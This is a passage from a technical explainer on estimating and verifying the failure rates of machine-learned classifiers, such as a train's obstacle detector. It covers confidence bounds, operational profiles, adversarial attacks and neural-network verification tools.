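| Its type, but no minimum for each type | No number is enough |

The assessor who knows less recovers confidence faster, which seems odd. In the last row, the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never makes this type of error. Under the worst prior, every good monitor is like this, so a single such error rules them all out. A real assessor is unlikely to hold so extreme a belief, but the example shows that merging the two types of failure can make a supposedly cautious estimate too optimistic. When the log does not record the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest value.

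They also dropped the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If an assessor has any doubt about independence, a growing run of correct decisions at first raises the guaranteed confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without errors could come from either a reliable monitor or an unreliable one that has so far encountered only easy traffic.

### The limits of testing

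Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

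Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from its record during debugging. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first and sixth bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

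Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is 50%. The program would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

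A good development record adds little to this. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems to depend less heavily on software. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Even that probability is 130 times too high for the train's classifier.

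Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. The train's detector is such a system. If it needs a tenth of a second per decision, a computer can run 3.9 million test encounters in four and a half days. It is difficult to obtain that many realistic, independent encounters with correct labels. A simulator can generate them, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers then have to trust the simulation and the program that decides which answers are right.

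Some engineers responded to these arguments by rejecting failure probabilities for software altogether. Others used the arguments to defend aviation's practice of certifying software by its development process. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups, because asking which process gives better assurance means asking how often the resulting systems fail. They also deny having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴, because what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4 but states that ultra-high reliability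 is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Conventional software can sometimes avoid the testing problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a small program may contain no faults, and that careful development and mathematical proof are evidence for this. That argument does not help with a classifier that has already missed obstacles in testing.

### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers a different kind of limit, which developers can calculate from the training data. A generalisation bound has the form

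true error ≤ error on the training data + margin

and holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The margin is necessary because training selects, from a huge number of possible networks, one that happens to do well on these particular images. In the simplest version, with H possible networks and n independent training images, the margin is

√[(ln H + ln 20) ÷ 2n]

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is 3.3, so the true error is at most 330%. This bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

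If developers test one finished network on new images, H is 1 and the margin shrinks to √(3/2n). For 1,000 images that is 3.9 percentage points, so a measured 4% gives a bound of 7.9%, compared with 5.2% from the exact calculation. At low error rates this bound is far looser than the exact one, because the margin falls only with the square root of n. To bring the bound down to the train's limit, developers would need 2.5 trillion error-free tests, compared with 3.9 million under the exact calculation.

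Researchers have found tighter bounds for neural networks, for example by showing that a much smaller network can do nearly the same job. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using such bounds in safety engineering. Developers would train a classifier, measure its error in controlled experiments and calculate a generalisation bound. If the bound was too high, they would add data and repeat the process. Otherwise they would enter the bound in the hazard analysis and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate.

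Using an upper bound instead of the measured error is sound practice, and the proposal would give learned components a bound on their error probability, which conventional software usually lacks. But the available bounds are far too loose. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that one of the better ones still differed from the measured error "by magnitudes", although it ranked networks in roughly the right order. For the train, even a bound of 5% would give a hazard rate about 42,000 times the tolerable one. The theory also assumes that training images and future images come from the same distribution, but adding difficult images after each round changes the training distribution. Kaindl and Kramer note this problem but do not solve it. When developers can obtain a separate test set, the exact confidence bound is simpler and much tighter.

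A loose bound can be enough if other equipment catches most of the errors. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a maximum error probability of 0.124 for a learned classifier from the safety objectives of the whole system. Testers could support that bound with 23 error-free independent tests.

Most generalisation bounds also cover the average error over all images, which, like overall accuracy, reveals little about misses when obstacles are rare. If a fraction π of the images contain an obstacle, a bound B on the average error guarantees only that

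miss probability ≤ B/π

In the earlier test, one image in ten showed an obstacle and 1.3% of all answers were wrong. Judging from that average alone, the miss rate could be as high as 13%. On a real railway, perhaps one image in a million shows an obstacle, so a detector could miss every obstacle and still have an average error of only one in a million.

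## How often each kind of input occurs, by chance or by attack

A bound on the miss probability applies only to the mix of obstacles in the test. If the mix changes, for example with the winter timetable, the miss rate can rise even though the classifier is unchanged. Engineers therefore need to know how often each kind of input occurs in use, which software engineers call the operational profile.

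### Weighting errors by frequency

The earlier calculation for day and night extends to m kinds of obstacle, provided that every obstacle belongs to exactly one. If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of all encounters and the classifier misses a fraction pᵢ of that kind, the overall miss probability is

p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₘpₘ

The shares depend on the railway and the miss probabilities on the classifier. In this invented example, the same classifier runs on two lines:

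| Kind of obstacle | Missed | Share on a lowland line | Share on a mountain line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in clear weather | 0.5% | 90% | 40% |
| Vehicle in fog or darkness | 5% | 8% | 30% |
| Fallen tree or rock | 20% | 2% | 30% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **1.25%** | **7.7%** |

If a train meets two obstacles a day, it has a dangerous miss about every 40 days on the lowland line and about every six and a half days on the mountain line. Rare kinds of obstacle can cause a large share of the misses. On the lowland line, trees and rocks are only 2% of encounters but cause almost a third of the misses.

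Many projects describe only an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. This description can include fog without specifying how often fog occurs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* therefore treats a careful description of the input probabilities as a key requirement when defining the domain.

Testers can use the same sum to correct for the mix of images in a test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. It is 90.7% at the actual ratio in Germany, which is about four cats to three dogs. Testers can obtain this figure from either test by scoring cats and dogs separately and weighting the two results by that ratio.

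Developers often have good reasons to test with an unrealistic mix of inputs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to remove and so favours difficult cases, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. If developers tested equal numbers of the three kinds of obstacle in the table, they would measure a miss rate of 8.5%, which is wrong for both lines. They can still use such a test if they know the true share of each kind of obstacle and reweight the results to match.

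Counting faults without weighting them can also mislead developers about what to fix. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

### Finding the frequencies

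Railway operators can estimate how often common conditions occur from weather records, timetables and train logs. Combinations, such as a lorry on a crossing in fog at dusk, are harder to estimate because the conditions are not independent. Fog is more common in autumn and at dawn, so multiplying the separate frequencies gives the wrong answer.

A Bayesian network can represent these dependences, but engineers normally have to enter a probability for every combination of linked conditions. Wiesbrock proposes that they enter only the frequency of each condition and a simple function for each dependence, such as one that makes temperatures higher in summer. An algorithm then fills in the other probabilities. The main example is automatic train operation, with tracks, signals, level crossings and weather. Engineers can draw representative test cases from the finished model or use it to reweight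 old test results. The method saves a lot of work, but the frequencies and functions that engineers enter still have to be right.

With a short log, the profile itself is uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with teams of language-model agents, handles this with a range instead of a single estimate for each share. If m of M logged demands are of one kind, the range runs from

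m ÷ (M + s) to (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2 and 3 foggy encounters among 200, the share of fog lies between 1.5% and 2.5%. A kind of obstacle that does not appear in the log at all could still make up as much as 1% of encounters. If the classifier missed all of those, they would add a full percentage point to the miss rate, which is about 13,000 times what the train's classifier is allowed.

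Engineers can avoid estimating how often a set of conditions occurs if they limit their claim to those conditions. Salako and Muhammad assess their driving monitor within one "operational slice", such as dry urban roads by day, at junctions with traffic lights and speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. The result does not apply outside the slice, for example at 16 metres per second. To get a figure for the whole journey, engineers would have to assess the other slices too and weight each one by how often it occurs.

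### The cell method

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the weighted sum to regions small enough that all inputs in a region should have the same correct answer. The goal is to estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from the operational profile.

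Zhao and colleagues take their main example from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, that is, a point in a square. A network assigns each point to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They found that the closest points of different classes were about 0.004 apart, then divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid of cells of that width.

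They used kernel density estimation to estimate how often inputs fall into each of these 62,500 cells. This method replaces every observed point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills together to form a surface. A cell's share of the profile is the height of the surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area.

They then drew random points from each cell and counted how many the network misclassified. If the cell contained labelled data, they took that label as correct. If it was empty, they took the network's most frequent answer there as correct. If it contained labels of both classes, they cautiously assumed the network was always wrong there.

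Finally, they multiplied each cell's error probability by its share and added the products. Both numbers are estimates, so they also calculated how uncertain each product is. For an error probability λ and a share q with variances V(λ) and V(q), the variance of the product is

λ²V(q) + q²V(λ) + V(λ)V(q)

If the estimates for all cells are independent, these variances add up to the variance of the total, from which the researchers derived an upper bound with 97.5% confidence. They repeated the procedure on two artificial datasets:

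| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, weighting raises the estimate because many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

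The last column is hard to reconcile with the first. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile. If so, the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same probability, yet it is almost four times as high as their estimate in the Siemens example and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. They attribute the gap to the networks' robustness. The rule for empty cells is a more worrying explanation. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its answer is still counted as correct and the cell's error probability is set to zero. The gap is smallest for the dense data, as one would expect if missing labels cause it.

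The confidence bound does not cover this kind of mistake. For the Siemens example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The published variance of 0.000004 would give a bound of about 0.88%, and the printed bound matches only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The cell estimates are also not independent. The kernels in the density estimate are 0.2 wide, or fifty cells, so the estimated shares of inputs in neighbouring cells come from largely the same data and their errors do not cancel out.

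### From points to photographs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Even if engineers distinguished only two levels of brightness per pixel, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to describe an image with a few numbers and to rebuild an approximation from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They divided this compressed space into cells and examined only the most frequent ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They estimated misclassification rates of 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10.

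For the cells left out, they suggest assuming that the classifier always fails. If the chosen cells cover 99% of use, this adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate. That may be acceptable for a classifier that is allowed to err on 5% of inputs, but not for the train's classifier.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, gave up trying to cover the space. They pick k images at random, estimate how often small random changes to each one cause an error, and weight the results by how common such images are:

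p ≈ (w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₖ)

They compared ordinary networks with networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers train on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

| Network | Ordinary test error | Estimated misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
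| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The MNIST estimate depends strongly on choices within the method. Both papers give the same training and test errors for the ordinary network, so it is probably the same one, but its estimated misclassification rate fell from 3.7% to 0.047%, a factor of 77. The second estimate is so low mostly because of the profile. Dong and colleagues report that the unweighted average was worse than the test error of 2.35%, so the weights alone reduced the estimate about fiftyfold. Those weights come from a density estimate in a compressed space, and nobody checked them against real use.

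On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on ordinary photographs but cut the estimated misclassification rate by more than two thirds. The estimate assumes that all small changes to the pixels are equally likely. The adversarially trained network may be the better choice if the camera produces such noise, but the other network is better if the camera mostly delivers clean images. Zhao, who worked on both papers, now stresses that engineers must show how often each variation occurs in use, and that similar pixels do not guarantee that two images have the same correct answer.

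Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. On test images, it reduced the wheeled robot's average precision, a combined score for detection quality, from 0.99 to 0.80. The researchers warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

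The method was more convincing on a hospital tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. This model has only 11 inputs, and the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples, so the arithmetic works when there are few inputs. For photographs, Dong and colleagues list the profile, the correct labels and the variation within each small region as open problems.

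### CUBICS: one estimate for each driving situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use much larger divisions that engineers can name, such as "rain at night". Each situation is a combination of conditions, so two kinds of weather, two wind strengths and two times of day give eight situations. They assume the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation. The data can come from tests or shadow mode, in which the classifier runs in a vehicle without influencing it.

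CUBICS records the evidence in subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that keeps track of how much evidence there is. After r successes and f failures, it divides a total of 1 into three parts:

- belief = r ÷ (r + f + 2)
- disbelief = f ÷ (r + f + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + f + 2)

The estimated success probability is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. This is the same as Bayesian estimation with a uniform prior. With no data, the uncertainty is 1, so the estimate is 50%.

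Sometimes the system cannot determine which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather when the classifier fails, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the estimates for all situations into an overall figure, weighting them by how often each situation is believed to occur.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 observations in eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen. The estimates approached the chosen rates but stayed more uncertain for rare situations. This confirms that the program works when its assumptions hold, but the simulation was built to satisfy them, and the program always received the true situation.

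The more informative test used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. The researchers trained YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, and counted how many of the labelled people it found:

| Situation | People found | Estimated success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
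| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. Engineers could collect more foggy images or prevent the vehicle from driving itself in fog.

Combining the situations must give 65.3% again, because the researchers weighted each one by its frequency in the same dataset. The figure therefore applies to the mix of situations in BDD100K, and an operator in a foggier region would need different weights.

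Only the uncertainty changed, rising about 21-fold from 0.000081 when all people were pooled to 0.00174 for the combined estimate. By the formula above, the combined estimate is as uncertain as one based on about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Its margin of error is roughly four and a half times as wide, about 3 percentage points either way instead of 0.6.

Much of the increase follows from the way subjective logic combines estimates, although Herd and colleagues attribute it to thinly tested situations and to doubt about how often each one occurs. When the frequencies are known, subjective logic takes a weighted average of the uncertainties. A situation with n of the N people has an uncertainty of about 2/n and a weight of n/N, so it contributes about 2/N however large it is. Twenty situations then give about twenty times the pooled uncertainty, even if the detector performs equally well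 in all of them. In an ordinary weighted estimate, the random errors of the situations partly cancel, and the margin of error would be about the same as for the pooled figure. The factor of 21 is a useful reminder that the evidence is spread thinly, but engineers should not treat it as a measured loss of precision.

The researchers also raised the assumed share of the uncertainty that counts towards success from 10% to 90%. The estimate for fog rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the estimate for clear days changed by only 0.04 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the data contained a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. CUBICS estimated a success probability of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than concluding that the detector never finds trucks in fog.

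Wrong weather labels are more dangerous than Herd and colleagues suggest, because such errors can create false confidence. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and concluded that this makes the situations look more alike without creating false confidence. But by their own formula, if only 5% of the people seen on clear days are mislabeled as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated success rate there rises from 25% to 61%, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.008.

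Dividing the situations more finely would make the failure rate within each one more nearly constant, but would soon leave too little data for each. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations. Testers would need 299 error-free trials in each, or nearly 18 million in total, to show that every failure probability is below 1%. CUBICS also gives old and new observations the same weight, so it reacts slowly if the detector's performance changes.

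### How many observations are 22 people?

CUBICS treats every person as a separate trial. If the 22 people in fog were independent, the detector's true success probability in that situation would lie between about 8% and 45%, with 95% confidence.

Herd and colleagues used the standard validation set of 10,000 images, and *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts only one image in that set labelled as foggy at dawn or dusk. If Herd and colleagues kept the published labels, all 17 misses come from that one image. The whole set contains only 13 foggy images, so *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its BDD100K comparison as unrepresentative.

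People in one photograph share the same fog, light and camera settings, so the detector's results for them are correlated, like those for neighbouring video frames. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two people, the same correction gives

22 ÷ (1 + 21 × 0.3) ≈ 3

independent observations. Entering three observations with the same success rate into CUBICS raises the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.4 and the estimate from 25% to 34%. The correlation is an assumption, and nobody can estimate how much results vary between foggy scenes from a single scene. It would be safer to count images or drives as the trials, as Patel and Jung recommend for video sequences.

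The pooled figure is less affected, because its 24,650 people come from many images, but it still gives crowded scenes too much weight. A photograph of 40 people at a crossing counts 40 times as much as one of a single person on a dark road. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that missing someone close to the car matters more than missing someone far away. Both problems can occur within a single situation, and CUBICS does not separate them there.

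### When somebody chooses the inputs

All these estimates assume that inputs arise without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, but an attacker deliberately presents inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reliability and safety, which engineers can study in benign conditions, from security, which requires them to analyse a malicious actor. Herd and colleagues likewise exclude adversarial conditions that the list of situations does not anticipate.

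An attacker can replace the natural shares in the weighted sum with shares of their choosing. Suppose the classifier always misses one kind of obstacle, which makes up one in a billion natural encounters. This obstacle adds only 10⁻⁹ to the miss probability, so no realistic test would reveal the problem. If an attacker presents nothing else, the miss rate is 100%. A very low natural miss rate therefore puts no limit on the miss rate under attack. Even a natural miss rate of zero would not limit it, because an attacker can create inputs that never occur naturally and so have no weight in the profile.

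The MNIST network makes far fewer errors under random changes than under attack. Dong and colleagues estimated that it misclassifies about 1 in 2,100 inputs when images vary at random, with no pixel changing by more than 0.3 on a scale from black to white. They also ran a program that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, which was 0.198 on average. For the average to be that low, the search must have found an error within the 0.3 limit for at least a third of the images.

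Adversarial training greatly increased the average change an attacker has to make to the images, to 0.514. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.032 to 0.337. These figures measure the size of the change an attacker needs, not the probability that anyone will attack. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, so a better search might find a smaller one.

Engineers could try to include attacks in the failure rate. If a fraction α of encounters are attacks and a fraction s of those succeed, the miss probability is

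(1 − α) × p + α × s

A fleet of 1,000 trains meets about 730,000 obstacles a year, and the classifier's limit is 0.56 misses a year across the fleet. One successful attack every 21 months, anywhere in the fleet, would be enough to reach that limit.

The formula is correct, but unlike the share of fog, α and s are not stable. Someone who finds a working attack can repeat it, and every train with the same network has the same weakness. Ten years without an attack might mean that the network is hard to fool, or only that nobody has tried. Once a successful attack is published, engineers can infer little about the next month from those ten years.

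### Rating how feasible an attack is

Security analysts usually rate how difficult an attack would be instead of estimating how often it will happen. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, they work out what an attacker could damage and which steps would lead to that damage. They then rate the feasibility of each route as high, medium, low or very low. One method in the standard bases this rating on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access and equipment that an attack requires.

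The analysts combine this feasibility rating with the severity of the consequences to decide which risks to deal with first. An attack on the train's detector that needs months of work and a copy of the network would get a lower rating than one anybody could carry out with a purchased object. The rating can change even if the train doesn't, for example when somebody publishes a tool that does the difficult part of the attack.

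These ratings are ranks, like the scores in a failure modes and effects analysis, so engineers cannot use them to calculate a failure rate. Engineers can still add the attack to the fault tree as an event without a number, to see whether it causes the hazard alone or only together with another failure.

Experiments on real objects help analysts make these ratings. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) reports that a research classifier, judging each video frame separately, misread an altered real stop sign in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) reports tests of published attacks on the sign recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but most did not work on other systems, and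 the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it, so hiding the sign for part of the approach is not enough. The feasibility of an attack therefore depends on the whole vehicle as well as the classifier. The success rates also cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. A car that resists all of them may still fail against a new one, so analysts have to review their ratings as new attacks appear.

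## Calculating error probabilities from the network itself

All the estimates so far come from running the classifier and scoring its outputs, so they depend on which inputs the testers tried. Electrical engineers can use a circuit diagram to calculate the highest voltage that could ever reach a component, without running the circuit. Developers know a frozen network just as completely, because they can read every weight and follow every multiplication. In principle, they could use this knowledge to calculate how often the network errs, or to prove that it never errs under certain conditions.

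Existing methods can calculate error probabilities from the network itself when it has only a few inputs, but for networks that process camera images, they can so far solve only much narrower problems.

### Proving a property of a small network

Suppose a very simple detector receives two numbers between 0 and 1, an object's contrast x and its size y. (The detector is invented.) Its first layer calculates

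h₁ = max(0, x + y) and h₂ = max(0, x − y)

and its second layer calculates the score s = h₁ − h₂. The detector reports an obstacle if the score is at least 0.4.

Engineers want to prove that it reports every object whose contrast and size are both at least 0.5. There are infinitely many such objects, so they cannot test them all. Interval arithmetic covers them in one calculation, by passing ranges through the network instead of single values:

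- x and y each lie between 0.5 and 1.
- x + y therefore lies between 1 and 2, and x − y between −0.5 and 0.5.
- After the first layer, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5.
- The score lies between 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 − 0 = 2.

Even the lowest of these scores is above 0.4, so the detector cannot miss such an object.

The calculated range always contains the true range but is often too wide. The lowest score these objects can get is 1, but the calculated minimum is lower because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs a contrast of 0.5, with the largest h₂, which needs a contrast of 1, and no object has both. Over all possible inputs, interval arithmetic gives a minimum score of −1, although the true minimum is 0. Verification tools narrow the calculated range by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges and repeating the calculation for each, a method called branch and bound.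 Splitting the contrast at 0.5 raises the guaranteed minimum from −1 to −0.5.

### From a yes or no to a probability

A verification tool normally returns yes or no. For the property "the detector reports every object", it returns no, because the detector misses small, faint ones. A safety engineer also needs to know how many objects the detector misses.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) count the inputs that violate a property. They use an ordinary verification tool to check whether a region contains any inputs that violate the property and whether it contains any that satisfy it. If it contains both, they split the region in half and check each half. Otherwise, all the inputs in the region violate the property or all satisfy it. The violation rate is the combined share of inputs in the violating regions. In their two-input example, with each input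 rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs (87.7%) violate the property.

The same idea works for the obstacle detector. The table shows what interval arithmetic can prove after dividing the square of possible inputs into equal boxes:

| Boxes | Certainly missed | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 14.1% and 39.1% |
| 256 | 14.8% | 12.5% | 14.8% and 27.3% |
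| 1,024 | 17.7% | 6.3% | 17.7% and 23.9% |

The exact rate is 22%. The cell method also divides the inputs into small regions, but it samples from each one, whereas these limits hold with certainty.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) extends this to inputs that are not all equally likely. The method adds up the probabilities of the boxes instead of their sizes, and splits the most probable undecided boxes first. Boetius et al. tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give uncrewed aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. On one robustness problem it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program on a more powerful computer. On a new set of problems with one to eight inputs, it solved seven of the eight within an hour. The published method does not account for rounding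 errors in its own arithmetic.

Like the cell method, this method is impractical for whole camera images, which have far more than eight inputs. In the table, the number of undecided boxes doubles, from 16 to 32 to 64, each time the uncertainty halves, because these boxes lie along the line that separates detected objects from missed ones. With three inputs that line becomes a surface, and the number quadruples instead. With eight inputs it grows about 128-fold. Marzari and colleagues proved that exact counting belongs to a class of problems, called #P-complete, for which every known exact method can take exponentially long. Their faster randomised method gives a lower limit on the violation rate that is correct with a chosen probability.

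### What verification tools can do in 2026

Tools that only have to answer yes or no can handle much larger networks. They can split the problem by whether a particular neuron is active instead of dividing up every input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 such tools performed on standard problems in July. The last column gives the most problems any one tool solved, whether by proof or counterexample.

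| Network | Question | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs and 300 neurons | Does the network obey a safety rule over a whole range of situations? | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, 138 million weights | Can given changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values alter the answer? | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object classifier | Does the answer survive a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm? | 99 of 100 |
| Small YOLO object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | Does at least one box still find the object after small changes? | 66 of 72 |
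| Traffic sign classifiers | Does the answer survive small changes to the pixels? | 36 of 45 |

For the traffic signs, all 36 solutions are counterexamples, and no tool proved a single image safe.

The number of weights matters less than one might expect. VGG16 is large, but each property checked on it concerns changes to one photograph. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of airspace, and the tools can check them because the networks have only five inputs. Nobody used a tool to prove that an image classifier recognises every pedestrian, because that property can't be written in terms of pixels.

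The most useful figures for estimating a failure rate come from networks that developers had trained to be easy to verify. For one of them, a tool spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 small colour photographs, trying to prove that the network's answer was right and stayed right when every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of the full range. It succeeded for 66.0% of the photographs and ran out of time on 6.6%. Even if the network passed this test on all the undecided photographs, it would fail on more than 27%. A wider version of the network was right slightly more often on unaltered photographs, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3%. Because the photographs are a sample and each proof covers only one photograph and its close neighbours, engineers still need a confidence bound to draw conclusions about other photographs.

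The tools also make mistakes. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's result deserves caution because it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere, and these 200 problems cannot expose false proofs because their designers had removed most images with counterexamples. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, engineers who rely on a proof also have to allow for the chance that the tool is wrong.

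### Looking for rare failures on purpose

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can still sample more efficiently than by drawing inputs at random. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle whenever the sensor noise is more than 5 standard deviations above its average. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the miss probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With n random samples, the typical relative error of an estimate of a small probability p is about

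1 ÷ √(np)

To get it down to 10%, engineers would need about 350 million samples.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for this with weights. If p(x) is the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, then

failure probability = average, over inputs drawn from q, of [p(x) ÷ q(x) if x causes a failure, otherwise 0]

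In the example, engineers could draw the noise from a distribution centred on 5 instead of 0. About half the samples would then be misses, each with a very small weight. A miss at exactly 5 standard deviations, for instance, counts as 3.7 millionths of a miss.

Multilevel splitting approaches the failure in steps. Engineers choose a score for how close an input is to causing a failure, and a series of thresholds L₁, L₂, … up to the failure itself. The failure probability is then

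P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × …

The method starts with ordinary random inputs and keeps those with the highest scores, for example the top 10%. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold. It copies these inputs and changes the copies at random, accepting only changes that keep the score above the threshold and respect the original distribution. It then keeps the top 10% of the new set and repeats the process. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million, and a seventh reaches the failure.

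| Method | Samples for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 350 million |
| Multilevel splitting | 40,000 |
| Importance sampling | 570 |

The figure for splitting assumes that the altered copies are independent. In practice they are not, and making them nearly independent takes many extra runs of the network.

Importance sampling works well here because the engineers already know where the failures are. Suppose the detector also misses obstacles when the noise is more than 5 standard deviations below average. The true miss probability is then twice as high, but samples centred on +5 will practically never include such a case. The estimate stays at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and its calculated error does not reflect the missed failures. Engineers worry about unexpected weaknesses of this kind in learned classifiers.

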